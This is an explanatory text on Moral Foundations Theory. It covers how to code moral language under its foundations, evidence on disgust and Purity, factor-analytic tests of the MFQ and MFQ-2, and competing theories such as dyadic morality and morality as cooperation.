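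So no rule can convert old Fairness labels into new ones. When Trager and colleagues recoded tweets by hand, they moved one that tells police officers to treat everyone equally from Fairness to Equality, and one that accuses a phone company of fraud from Cheating to the negative pole of Proportionality. Some of their other choices look less settled. They give "injustice" as a typical word for violations of Equality, but assign Proportionality to a tweet whose whole point is that injustice should upset people. They also sum up the split as fairness of procedure (Proportionality) against equality of outcome (Equality), though the definition they cite puts equal treatment, which is largely a matter of procedure, under Equality. A project that adopts the newer scheme needs to decide for itself how to label text about procedures, such as a biased trial or a rigged vote.

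The word "equity" can mean nearly opposite things in an old article on workplace psychology and a recent diversity statement. In the equity theory of the 1960s, it meant rewards in proportion to what people put in, so it belonged with Proportionality. Atari and colleagues avoid the word because many people now use it for equal outcomes across groups.

Equality also fits the earlier theory a little awkwardly. Haidt and Graham wrote in 2007 that fairness was an excellent candidate for a universal value but that equality of outcome or status was not, since few societies seek it. Atari and colleagues base the split on earlier studies of justice beliefs and on their own surveys in 25 populations. In principle, the distinction could help label text even where few writers want equal outcomes.

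### Loyalty/Betrayal

Atari and colleagues describe loyalty as "intuitions about cooperating with ingroups and competing with outgroups". An ingroup is any group that a person counts as their own. Chimpanzee troops fight over territory, and Graham and colleagues argue that such contests mattered far more once humans had language, weapons and tribal markers. People who readily formed cohesive groups were more often on the winning side. The virtues of loyalty include patriotism and self-sacrifice for the group. Haidt and Graham count failing to help the group as a violation, especially in a conflict. They add that strongly loyal people can see even criticism of their country during a war as treason.

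The Loyalty vignette in the study of pro-choice and pro-life women originally described the American ambassador joking in Britain about how stupid Americans are. The researchers worked in Poland, so they changed this to a Polish ambassador in Germany. The joke need not injure or cheat anyone, so it is a good example of a Loyalty violation on its own.

Coders apply the Loyalty label more widely than its definition suggests. Trager and colleagues give "I will never leave your side" as an example of Loyalty in speech, although it may involve only two people and no rival group. This seems sensible, since none of the other four foundations fits a promise to stand by a friend better.

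The confusion of Loyalty with Authority goes back to 2004, when Haidt and Joseph still treated loyalty as a virtue of hierarchy. Loyalty is owed to fellow members of a group, while Authority concerns relations between people of higher and lower rank. A text that urges the party to stand behind its leader can easily contain both.

### Authority/Subversion

Atari and colleagues define Authority by "deference toward legitimate authorities and the defense of traditions", which people see as sources of stability and protection from chaos. Many primates live in hierarchies, and individuals gain from good relations with those above and below them. Haidt and Graham point out that human rank depends less on force than on prestige and willing deference. Trager and colleagues list leadership and respect for tradition as virtues, and disorderliness and resentment of hierarchy as vices.

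The definition of Authority depends heavily on the word "legitimate", and people disagree about who is legitimate. The practical solution is to use the writer's view of who is. Trager and colleagues label as Authority both a tweet that tells immigrants to obey the law and a quotation in which Jesus asks his followers to keep his commandments.

The Authority foundation covers respect for tradition as well as obedience. A complaint that a couple has dropped the old wedding vows may therefore fall under Authority, even though nobody gave an order.

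### Purity/Degradation

Purity consists of "intuitions about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation". Graham and colleagues connect it with changes that exposed human ancestors to more infection, such as living on the ground, forming larger and denser groups, and eating more meat, some of it scavenged. They suggest that people who were quick to avoid risky food and sick companions had an advantage. Cultures can build very specific rules on these intuitions. According to work that Atari and colleagues cite, a Brahmin son in India who eats meat or cuts his hair in the ten days after his father's death violates purity practices connected with "death pollution".

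The virtues include cleanliness, chastity, temperance and piety. On the negative side, Haidt and Graham say that people who seem ruled by lust, gluttony, greed or anger are seen as less than human. Greed is a surprising inclusion, since most complaints about greedy landlords or bankers are about money and belong under Fairness. To code such a complaint under this foundation, a coder would need some sign that the writer thinks greed degrades the greedy person.

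Researchers also word the definition of Purity differently. *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* asked participants how well a behaviour fitted a category of things "felt to be unclean, unnatural, and contaminated or polluted". The 2023 definition omits "unnatural", and Atari and colleagues report that an earlier questionnaire item containing the word was hard to translate for Iranian respondents. If the definition includes "unnatural", a text against genetically modified crops counts as Purity almost automatically; otherwise, the writer has to express some worry about contamination.

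Purity is most often confused with Care, because most contaminants also make people ill. "The factory poisoned the river and our children are sick" is about harm, whereas "The factory defiled a sacred river" is about Purity, and a writer could say it even if nobody drank the water.

### The dispute over disgust

Purity is the only foundation with a single emotion, disgust, in Graham and colleagues' table. Haidt, Paul Rozin and others have proposed that disgust first kept people from swallowing dangerous food, then from touching sources of infection, and finally from acts that debase the soul. If so, seeing someone desecrate a holy object should evoke the same emotion as stepping in excrement.

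In *Disgust and the Sacred*, Kollareth and Russell (2018) argue that the usual evidence can't show this, for two reasons. First, many of the test stories combine sacrilege with dirt. One of their examples is the story from the 1993 interviews in which a woman cleans her bathroom with a flag, since people expect germs in a bathroom. Second, the English word "disgust" also expresses anger and disapproval, as when somebody says a tax policy disgusts them. "Grossed out" is a better name for the reaction to putrid things.

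They therefore wrote each story in four versions. In the basic version of one story, a man uses a precious work of art as a doorstop. In the second version he urinates on the art, which adds pathogens. In the third he uses a large silver crucifix as the doorstop, which adds sacrilege, and in the fourth he urinates on the crucifix. In the first study, 80 students in Boston and 80 in the Indian state of Kerala rated ten emotions that an observer would feel. In the second, 120 American and 120 Indian Christians read new stories, in which every sacrilege broke a Christian norm, and rated their own feelings. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 7, with both countries combined.

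| Emotion | Basic wrong | Pathogens added | Sacrilege added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossed out, study 1 | 1.12 | 3.50 | 1.29 | 3.43 |
| "Disgust", study 1 | 2.10 | 3.33 | 2.63 | 3.64 |
| Anger, study 1 | 2.49 | 3.05 | 3.42 | 3.86 |
| Grossed out, study 2 | 1.26 | 4.71 | 1.45 | 4.63 |
| "Disgust", study 2 | 3.21 | 4.19 | 3.80 | 4.59 |
| Anger, study 2 | 4.03 | 4.67 | 4.47 | 5.19 |

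Pathogens, but not sacrilege, made people feel grossed out. When sacrilege came without pathogens, people rated anger highest, but they also reported sadness, contempt and shame, which fits a general bad feeling better than one specific emotion. In the second study, sacrilege raised ratings of the word "disgust" slightly more than it raised ratings of anger, so it would be an exaggeration to say that sacrilege produces anger instead of disgust.

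One reply from defenders of the link between sacrilege and disgust is that Westerners have lost much of their sense of purity and treat sacrilege as a violation of somebody's rights, which would explain why it angers them. Kollareth and Russell tested this in India and found that participants there were no more disgusted by sacrilege than the Americans were. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because most of the Kerala students and everyone in the second study were Christians, while the fieldwork that inspired the theory took place in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town.

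Joshua Rottman, Yoel Inbar and others reply that averages are the wrong evidence. Even if a sacrilege makes most people more angry than disgusted, those most disgusted by it may condemn it most. Kollareth and Russell did find that ratings of "disgust" predicted how immoral people thought a pathogen-free sacrilege was. But anger predicted this about as well in most of their comparisons, and feeling grossed out predicted it in none. So ratings of "disgust" do seem to predict condemnation, as the defenders argue, but they don't seem to measure how grossed out people feel.

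A narrower version of the theory would limit Purity to the sacredness of a person's own body and soul. Rottman and colleagues found that readers of obituaries for people who had died by suicide condemned the suicide more when they felt more disgust. Kollareth and others later replicated the result with the word "disgust" but not with "grossed out". Kollareth and Russell concede that they measured emotions only through words, and that measuring facial expressions or bodily reactions might give a different result.

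Their choice of stories could also be criticised, because they had written new ones. Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022), in *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, addressed this by taking stories from research that supported the idea of a purity domain. They ran four studies on American internet users, the largest with 1,312 people. Participants found violations unrelated to health, such as selling one's soul, more disgusting but less gross than unhealthy acts, such as eating putrid food. They found acts that harmed other people more disgusting than either kind, and more likely to taint the soul. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which disgust and a tainted soul distinguish Purity violations from others.

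Participants also judged most of the purity violations to be only slightly immoral, if immoral at all. Kollareth and colleagues suspect that earlier scales inflated the condemnation because they started at "not immoral" and ran upwards, so a careless or random answer could only raise the immorality rating. Their own scale had a neutral point in the middle. Kollareth and Russell used the older kind of scale in 2018, so the immorality ratings in that study may also be too high, though this would not explain why sacrilege scored higher than the matched ordinary wrongs.

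Other work gives different grounds for separating disgust from Purity. *Beyond Purity* reports that people felt more disgust at animal cruelty and more anger at domestic abuse, although both are harms. It proposes that people feel disgust at bad character and anger at the act and its consequences. The conduct people find disgusting also differs by culture. According to *Disgust*, a textbook chapter, North Americans report moral disgust at violations of individual rights, Japanese people at failures to uphold the norms of a group or relationship, and people in Hindu cultures at violations of caste or purity.

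The evidence counts strongly against using disgust to define Purity. Sacrilege still affects moral judgement, since people in both 2018 studies judged an act worse when it was sacrilegious. But the theory assigns current triggers to a foundation because they set off the same mechanism as the original ones. Without a shared reaction, there is less reason to put spoiled meat and blasphemy in one category. Supporters could say that disgust explains only where the concern began, and that people no longer need to feel it, but that would not meet the theory's own requirement of a shared mechanism.

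Text analysts can keep the Purity label as long as they apply it to ideas about contamination and sacredness, and it might help to record the two separately. But they can't safely treat the word "disgusting" as evidence of Purity. For example, Trager and colleagues label a tweet as Purity because its writer is disgusted by shops that exploit a storm to sell goods. The tweet complains about exploitation and doesn't suggest contamination, so Care or Fairness would fit it better.

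### Hard cases

People who design test items mostly avoid cases on the boundary between foundations. *'It's not just immoral!'*, a study of how people dehumanize wrongdoers, accepts that a single act can violate several foundations, but each of its stimuli is a clear example of one violation. Real texts are less clear-cut, and Trager and colleagues let coders assign as many foundations as a text needs. The question in each case below is therefore which labels the published definitions support.

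If a writer condemns a parent for hitting a child, Care certainly applies, because its definition covers physical damage. The 2023 definition of Authority does not support adding that label for the parent's abuse of power. It concerns deference, and the vices that Trager and colleagues list are faults of people who resist a hierarchy. But in 2007 Haidt and Graham included good leadership among the virtues of Authority and described bad leaders as despotic, exploitative or inept, so on their account the label fits a brutal parent. In the vignettes, a husband who decides what his wife may wear is classed under Liberty, a sixth foundation that Haidt proposed in 2012, which suggests a third way to label the abuse of power. Complaints about such abuse are common in political text, so any coding guide has to say whether Authority covers them. The council text earlier got no Authority label under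 the 2023 definition, but it might have under the 2007 account. If the writer instead defends the parent because the child was insolent, Authority applies on every account.

Adultery can fall under Fairness, Loyalty or Purity. Graham and colleagues list marital fidelity among the current triggers of Fairness, presumably because marriage is a two-way partnership, and chastity as a virtue of Purity. Trager and colleagues place cheating and abandonment under Loyalty, although a couple is not much like a coalition with rivals. With no further detail, "he cheated on her" fits Fairness on the 2013 account and Loyalty on the newer one. The newer, six-foundation scheme also splits Fairness into Equality and Proportionality, and neither fits adultery well. A broken promise between spouses has little to do with merit, and it resembles Equality only in that one partner has failed to return like for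 like. Loyalty is probably the better choice in that scheme. Purity applies only if the text gives some sign of it, such as a reference to sin or defilement.

**Tax evasion.** The label here depends almost entirely on the reason the writer gives:

- "He drives on our roads and won't pay for them." This is Fairness, and Proportionality in the newer scheme.
- "He hid his money abroad while the country was fighting for its life." This is Loyalty, because he failed to come to the group's aid.
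- "The law is the law." This is Authority.
- "The clinic closed because of people like him, and patients died." This is Care.

A bare report that someone evaded tax cannot be confidently labelled with any of the five foundations. Most readers would probably think of fairness, but the label should describe what the text expresses rather than how readers might react.

**Desertion from an army** has good support as both Betrayal (Loyalty) and Subversion (Authority), because a soldier who deserts abandons his comrades and defies his officers. Haidt and Graham's remark about people who fail the group in a conflict describes him almost exactly, so Loyalty is the stronger choice when the text doesn't say why the desertion was wrong. "He left his friends to die in that trench" is Loyalty, with Care for the friends, while "He disobeyed a direct order" is Authority. If he joins the enemy, the treason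 matters far more than the insubordination, and most writers will mention only the treason.

**Flag burning.** Haidt and Graham discuss pledging allegiance to the flag as a ritual that strengthens group solidarity, which supports the label Loyalty. Trager and colleagues describe Purity as covering sacred objects as well as people, so Purity may also apply if the writer calls the flag sacred. The 2023 definition of Purity is less helpful because it refers to contamination and degradation, and it is unclear whether burning a flag contaminates it. Authority applies if the writer complains that protesters have broken the law or insulted the state. None of the definitions naturally fits a defence of the burning as free expression.

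Refusing a vaccine has no label by itself, and the two sides of the dispute use different foundations. A parent who refuses may describe the vaccine as filth in a child's blood (Purity) or fear an injury (Care). Critics may answer that the parent endangers other children (Care), benefits from protection that other families provide (Fairness), lets the community down (Loyalty) or ignores doctors (Authority). The most common slogan, "My body, my choice", may be the hardest to place, because it is a moral claim about freedom from other people's control, which none of the five definitions covers. A coder who has to choose from the five might pick Purity because the slogan mentions a body, or Fairness because it sounds like a claim of rights, but either label would hide the writer's point about freedom.

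## Whether there are five foundations, one or more

The moral claim in the slogan "My body, my choice" fits none of the five foundations, so the list may be too short. Critics have also called the list arbitrary because of how Haidt and Joseph drew it up. In 2013, Graham and colleagues responded with five criteria for what counts as a foundation, guided by those the psychologist Paul Ekman had proposed for basic emotions such as fear and anger.

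1. People judge others by it even when the act does not affect them. Gossip is a good place to look for such judgements.
2. Violations set off quick, automatic feelings. A child who gets less than another child often shows it on their face within a second.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal. Hunter-gatherer societies carry extra weight, because they probably live more like the people among whom the foundations evolved.
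4. There is evidence that people are prepared for it before experience, either from other primates or from children too young to have learned it.
5. An established evolutionary theory explains what advantage it gave.

A candidate that meets all five must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list.

Graham and colleagues use Fairness as their model case. People in very different societies gossip about those who take more than their share, and nobody has found a society where reciprocity does not matter. But they admit that the evidence from other primates is mostly anecdotal and that researchers dispute the laboratory work. The evidence for Purity has a larger gap, since in 2013 they knew of no sign of it in other primates or in infants. For Authority, they had evidence from other primates but not from infants. They point out that children play games about catching "cooties",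 an imaginary contagion, without any encouragement from adults. But these games start at seven or eight, when children have already had years to learn.

Two of the five foundations therefore did not fully meet the fourth criterion when Graham and colleagues published it. They would not see this as fatal, because they treat being a foundation as a matter of degree. They compare it with counting planets, since millions of objects orbit the sun but astronomers call only a few of them planets. If the comparison is right, the number of foundations depends partly on where one sets the cutoff.

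In 2013 Graham and colleagues rejected Equality because they thought it failed the requirement that each foundation be distinct. They argued that equal sharing is a special case of sharing by contribution, since people who contribute equally should receive the same. Ten years later, Atari and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, made Equality a foundation, the biggest revision of the list so far. They restated the five criteria but based the change more on survey results than on the criteria.

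### Liberty, Honor and Ownership

In 2007 the theory's authors offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate another foundation, or show that one of the five should be merged or dropped. Nobody won the full prize in the two years it was open, but three entries earned $500 each. John Jost proposed liberty, Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed a concern about waste and inefficiency, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership. The theory's authors now name Liberty, Honor and Ownership as especially good candidates. The table gives a rough assessment of these three candidates.

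| Criterion | Liberty | Honor | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging third parties | People condemn bullies who do not threaten them | Iranians bring it up when asked about moral values | People condemn theft from strangers |
| Quick feelings | Resentment of being dominated | Plausible | Fast intuitions about what belongs to whom |
| Widespread | Hunter-gatherers restrain men who try to dominate | Best documented in Iran | Present even among the !Kung of southern Africa |
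| Preparedness | Unclear | Unclear | Many animals recognize and guard their own territory |
| Evolutionary model | Alliances against a dominant individual | Protection of kin and their resources | Respect for possession avoids costly fights |

The case for adding Liberty as a foundation began with libertarians, whom the five foundations described badly. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) studied 11,994 self-described libertarians. Compared with liberals and conservatives, the libertarians endorsed individual liberty more strongly and every other moral principle more weakly. On a questionnaire without Liberty, they would appear to have few moral concerns.

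There is also some evidence that Liberty is distinct. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, describe a British study in which Harper and Rhodes added nine Liberty items to the MFQ. Three groups (compassion, traditionalism and liberty) described the answers better than six groups with one per foundation, so Liberty stayed separate while the established foundations merged.

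The evidence for honour as a foundation is narrower. In *Foundations of morality in Iran* (2020), Atari, Graham and Dehghani reported six studies with 1,945 participants and proposed *Qeirat* as an additional foundation there. The word covers a duty to protect one's family, one's partner and sometimes the nation from insult or intrusion. They call it a culture-specific set of values, which fits poorly with the third criterion unless honour in other societies turns out to be the same concern. *Qeirat* also correlates with Loyalty, Authority and Purity, so it may not be a distinct foundation.

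Ownership looks like the strongest candidate for an additional foundation. Atari and Haidt argued in 2023 that it may meet all five criteria, and on the published evidence it has a better claim to be a foundation than Purity does. Yet both versions of the MFQ measure Purity but not Ownership.

### How the questionnaire works

Most of the evidence on the number of foundations comes from the MFQ. For half of its 30 scored items, respondents rate how relevant something is to deciding what is right or wrong, such as whether somebody behaved cruelly (Care). For the other half, they agree or disagree with statements, such as that children need to learn respect for authority (Authority) or that the respondent is proud of their country's past (Loyalty). Two extra items are used to detect careless respondents. For example, anyone who rates being good at maths as very relevant to moral judgement is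 probably not reading the questions.

The Moral Foundations Vignettes ask people to judge particular acts, such as an ambassador joking abroad about compatriots, instead of principles. This suits a theory of quick intuitions better. But each act was chosen to violate only one foundation, so a clear separation between the foundations in people's answers would partly reflect that choice.

### What factor analysis can show

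Researchers test the list with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike. If a person's concern with Loyalty raises their agreement with every Loyalty item, people who agree strongly with one of these items should usually agree with the rest. The analysis treats the shared concern as a hidden quantity, called a factor, and estimates each item's loading, which is how closely the item follows the factor.

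The loadings predict how strongly any two items correlate. If two Loyalty items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, the predicted correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the second item belongs to Authority instead, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. Thirty items give 435 such correlations, and a model fits well when its predictions come close to all of them. Two figures commonly summarize the fit:

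- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which no items are related. A CFI of 0.80 means that the model removes about 80% of the misfit. Researchers usually want 0.95, though some accept 0.90.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))], where χ² measures the total misfit, df is the number of independent checks on the model, and N is the number of people. Lower is better, and 0.06 is a common limit.

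Zakharin and Bates fitted the five-factor model to data from 2,039 people in Britain. The fit was poor by both RMSEA (0.074, from χ² = 4,752 and df = 395) and CFI (0.724).

Factor analysis cannot detect a concern that no item measures, so even a perfect fit for five factors would not be evidence against Liberty as a further foundation. It also describes differences between people, which may not match the psychological mechanisms within each person. People with long arms usually have long legs, but arms and legs are still different limbs. Similarly, Loyalty and Authority could depend on separate intuitions that correlate because one kind of upbringing strengthens both. Items can also group together for reasons unrelated to morality, such as a shared format or some respondents' tendency to agree with everything.

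### Five factors in different populations

In 2011, Graham and others published the main test of the MFQ, with 34,476 people who had answered in English on a website. They compared models with one to six factors, and five correlated factors did best. The RMSEA was good at 0.046, but the CFI was only 0.824. The result favours five factors over fewer without showing that five describe the answers well. Zakharin and Bates collected later figures, some of which appear here:

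| Sample | People | Items used | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online (2011) | 26,014 | All 30 | 0.048 | 0.824 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | All 30 | 0.063 | 0.829 |
| Turkey, three samples | 1,432 | All 30 | 0.104 | 0.850 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | All 30 | 0.068 | 0.681 |
| Sweden, students | 540 | All 30 | 0.072 | 0.679 |
| 27 countries, modified model | 8,055 | Short form, 20 | 0.084 | 0.853 |
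| Western countries | 4,971 | Relevance only, 15 | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Non-Western countries | 1,997 | Relevance only, 15 | 0.060 | 0.940 |

Comparing groups requires a good fit in each one and a questionnaire that works the same way in all of them, which psychologists call measurement invariance. At the loosest level, the same items cluster together in every group. At a stricter level, their loadings also match. Scalar invariance, which is stricter still, means that two people with equally strong concerns give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to. Without it, a gap between two groups' average scores may only mean that they understand the items differently.

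Davis and colleagues tested scalar invariance with Black and White respondents in the United States and found that it did not hold. If Black students scored higher on Purity than White students, the gap might reflect a stronger concern or a different reading of an item about God or chastity. The failure occurred within one country and one language, so translation cannot explain it.

Iurino and Saucier gave the 20-item short form to students in 27 countries, mostly in an official language of each. In each of the first nine countries where they tried the standard model, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1. Correlations cannot exceed 1, and such estimates usually mean that the model has more factors than the data can support. The short form is a hard test of the model, since it has only four items per foundation and everyone answered them in the same order.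 But other questionnaires did better with the same respondents, so the sample probably did not cause the problem.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reached a much more favourable conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), using data from 30 societies. Their results are in the last two rows of the table, where the CFI is 0.94. But they pooled the societies into a Western and a non-Western group, which can hide differences within each. They also found that the loadings differed between the two groups, so the stability in their title applies to the grouping of the items, not to how strongly each item reflects its foundation.

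The format of the items explains part of the conflict. Doğruyol and colleagues used only the relevance items, while most of the poor results come from mixing relevance items with statements. People may answer all the relevance items a little alike simply because they look alike, and a five-factor model does not account for that. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) tested this on 464,229 people in *Measuring Morality*. Their model fit much better once it allowed for the two formats, so some of the poor fit comes from the questionnaire and not from the theory.

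When Zakharin and Bates added factors for the two formats to the model of their British data, the CFI rose only to 0.839, so format does not fully explain the poor fit. They then used half of the sample to build a more complex model with seven foundations, which reached 0.963. This model divides loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and community. It also divides purity into a concern with God and chastity and a concern with what is disgusting or unnatural, which is close to the earlier distinction between sacredness and contamination. The model fit well in the other half of the sample and in three mostly Western samples, but less well among Chinese students, where its CFI was 0.932.

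The final model's better fit is weaker evidence for seven foundations than it seems, because most of the improvement came from additions other than the two new foundations. Adding those two raised the comparative fit index (CFI) from 0.901 to 0.918. The other additions included one factor for a general tendency to score high and another that runs from left-leaning to right-leaning answers. The final model has 232 estimated parameters, compared with 100 in the plain five-factor model.

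The relations between the foundations also vary across populations. Atari and colleagues describe earlier work in which American answers formed two clusters, one of Care and Fairness and one of the other three foundations. In Iran, all five were densely connected. A researcher who groups the foundations into individualizing and binding ones should therefore check that the grouping holds in the population under study.

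### The second questionnaire

Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format when they designed the MFQ-2. They first tested 116 statements on 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 200 in each. The final version has 36 statements, six for each of Care, Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. One Equality statement is that the world would be better if all incomes were the same, and one Proportionality statement is that harder workers should end up richer.

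The paper's best-known fit figures are a CFI of 0.979 and an RMSEA of 0.024. They are not directly comparable with those from older studies, because they come from a more permissive method that lets every item load on every factor. Confirmatory factor analysis, the usual method in the older studies, gave 0.896 and 0.052. That is still better than most results for the first MFQ, even though the model had to fit 19 nations at once. But Atari and colleagues had used the same data to choose the final items, dropping 14 that loaded on more than one factor, so new samples give a fairer test.

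Equality and Proportionality did separate. Their correlation averaged 0.21 across the 19 nations. In Belgium it was about zero, so how much someone cared about equal incomes hardly predicted how much they cared about merit. It was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 0.47.

Purity remained the weakest foundation. The item comparing the body to a temple loaded more on Authority (0.37) than on Purity (0.21). About 40% of the Purity items' baseline levels differed between nations, above the accepted limit of 25%, so Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing national averages for Purity. The other five foundations met the limit, Loyalty only narrowly.

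Few independent studies have tested the MFQ-2. Researchers in Türkiye gave it to 1,099 people and reported excellent fit for six factors. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, registered a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people but have not yet reported results. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) re-analyses answers from trainee teachers in Ghana and reports a continuing debate over how many dimensions the questionnaires measure. A review of personality measures, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), finds limited support for the structure of the first MFQ outside the West and better results for the second. The six-factor version is the better instrument, but how well it works in most languages is still unknown.

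### One template of harm

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein deny that there are several foundations at all. Their theory of dyadic morality holds that every moral judgement concerns harm, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People understand wrongdoing through a template with two roles, an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it.
2. When an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, people automatically supply one. Someone who condemns a private sexual act may feel that it damages the person's soul, or children, or society.
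3. Judgements about impurity, disloyalty and disobedience therefore also depend on perceived harm.
4. Liberals and conservatives use the same template and disagree about who gets hurt.

If all four premises hold, Care is the only real foundation, and the others are names for different beliefs about harm. Sam Harris has made a similar argument about desecrating a Qur'an. He writes that people who object to it almost surely believe that some harm will follow, in this world or the next.

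The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Gray, Schein and Ward defended it in 2014 with experiments that, in their view, show that people automatically perceive suffering when they see a wrong. The interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia only partly support it. Adults often saw a victim in stories designed to be victimless, but perceived harm did not explain why some groups moralized the acts so much more than others. Gray and Schein could reply that people do not always report the harm they sense.

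It is harder to determine whether people condemn an act because they see a victim, or see a victim because they already condemn the act. Only the first order supports the third premise, and Haidt's social intuitionist model predicts the second. Showing that people see a victim quickly does not establish which comes first, because they may condemn the act even more quickly.

Graham and colleagues agree that harm may be the most typical moral concern, but object that the theory stretches "harm" to cover anything people think is bad. They also cite findings that a single template does not seem to explain. Bad smells made people's moral judgements harsher. People cared a great deal whether an assault was intentional, but much less whether incest was. Brain scans showed different activity when people read about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual deviance. These findings suggest that moral judgement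 involves more than one process, but not that it involves five in particular.

Gray and Jonathan Keeney questioned this kind of evidence in 2015. They found that the purity scenarios in earlier research were weirder and less severe than the harm scenarios. Incest is much rarer than assault, for example, so people might judge the two differently because incest is stranger rather than because it is impure. This criticism fits Kollareth and colleagues' finding that people thought most purity violations were only slightly immoral, if at all.

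Graham published a comment entitled "Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment", and Gray answered with "Disconfirming Moral Foundations Theory on Its Own Terms". As the titles suggest, Graham thinks that real differences remain even after the features that accompany them have been named. Gray thinks that the theory predicts distinct reactions to each kind of wrong, and that these do not appear in fair comparisons.

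If people call acts impure partly because they violate the normal order, then weirdness is part of impurity rather than a confound, and matching scenarios for weirdness removes some of what researchers want to study. A better test would compare ordinary impurities, such as drunkenness at a funeral, with bizarre injuries. Purity is separate from harm if the difference in people's judgments depends on the content of the acts. If it depends on how strange the acts are, Gray and Keeney are right.

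The criticism counts against Purity more than against pluralism as a whole. Graham and colleagues noted in 2013 that most experiments on whether the foundations involve separate processes compared Purity with Care or Fairness, and that few had looked at Loyalty and Authority. Neither side had much experimental evidence about those two.

### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry also divides morality into several parts, but he derives them from the recurring problems of cooperation that he thinks moral rules solve. Under his theory, morality as cooperation, each type of problem should produce one type of morality. He identifies seven: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

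This list has a clearer rationale than one compiled by counting what five authors mentioned. It includes Ownership, which is still a candidate foundation in MFT, and it separates returning a favour from dividing a resource, which the original Fairness foundation combines. According to Zakharin and Bates, Curry and colleagues also object that MFT leaves out heroism and includes Care and Purity, which they do not consider moral domains in their own right. Leaving out Care seems a serious drawback, because few readers would doubt that a complaint about the man who keeps a dog chained in the sun is moral, even though he breaks no rule of cooperation.

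Some researchers already combine the lists. *Separate and unequal* (2026), a study of how people judge others' behaviour, starts from Curry's domains and adds Equality, Proportionality and communal sharing from the relational models of Rai and Fiske.

Researchers have also compared dictionaries based on the two theories. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (2025) introduces a word list for Curry's seven domains, based on passages labelled by volunteers and paid workers recruited online. The paper compares it with earlier dictionaries, including the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), in ten analyses of news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media and films. The new dictionary did better in most of them.

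This shows that theories other than MFT can supply useful labels, but it is weak evidence that Curry's theory is true. A dictionary can perform better because its developers had better annotations or chose tests that suited it, and the eMACD's developers ran this comparison themselves. In the Turkish study, by contrast, MFT's questionnaire, the MFQ-2, explained more of the variation in the other measures than the questionnaire based on Curry's theory did. Those measures included moral behaviour with money at stake.

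### What a wrong list does to a count

The evidence does not show that the five foundations are natural kinds, meaning categories that exist whether or not anyone finds them useful, such as chemical elements. The labels can be used even if the foundations are not natural kinds and even if nativism is false. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (2026) similarly describes the evidence for five or six foundations as mixed, but says that people still distinguish in important ways between norms about harm, fairness and loyalty.

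The foundation labels can still be useful for analysing text even if the five-factor model fits questionnaire data poorly. People who value obedience also tend to value loyalty, so the two scores may merge into one factor, but a reader can still tell an appeal to obey a judge from an appeal to stand by one's team. Even if Gray and Schein are right that both appeals rest on a sense of harm, the writers give different reasons, and an analyst may want to count them separately.

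Errors in the list of foundations matter more when an analyst counts how many sentences fall under each one. Suppose two online forums each contain 100 moral sentences, 30 of which are about Fairness. The first forum also has 5 sentences about Liberty, and the second has 25. The coders have no Liberty label, so they put 80% of the Liberty sentences under Fairness because they sound like claims about rights. They therefore count 34 Fairness sentences in the first forum and 50 in the second, although both have 30.

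| | First forum | Second forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about Fairness | 30 | 30 |
| Liberty sentences labelled Fairness | 4 | 20 |
| Reported Fairness count | 34 | 50 |

The analyst will report nearly 50% more fairness language in the second forum than in the first, although the two do not differ. More data will not correct the error, because it occurs at the same rate in every batch. Agreement between coders will not reveal it if they all make the same choice, and a classifier trained on their labels can reach a high F1 score by reproducing it. A label for "moral, but none of these" would at least show how much moral language the list of foundations leaves out.

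## What the positive and negative poles mean

A text has positive polarity for a foundation if it is about people upholding that foundation, and negative polarity if it is about people violating it. Without polarity, a Fairness label could mean the text is about somebody dealing fairly or somebody cheating.

Most texts are easy to label as positive or negative, because people usually praise those who uphold a foundation and blame those who violate it. A coder can label hundreds of such texts correctly without noticing whether they are judging by the conduct described, the writer's verdict on it, or just the mood of the text. Which one they use matters only when the three would lead to different labels.

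### Competing definitions

Researchers define the poles in at least three ways. *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* (Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) describes the virtue words in earlier word lists as usually naming righteous actions, and the vice words as naming violations. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) defines the poles by what people should and should not do, so the positive pole of Care is a concern with caring for others and the negative pole is a concern with not harming them. In Trager and colleagues' guide, a judgement is positive when the writer praises or calls for moral behaviour, and negative when the writer criticises immoral behaviour.

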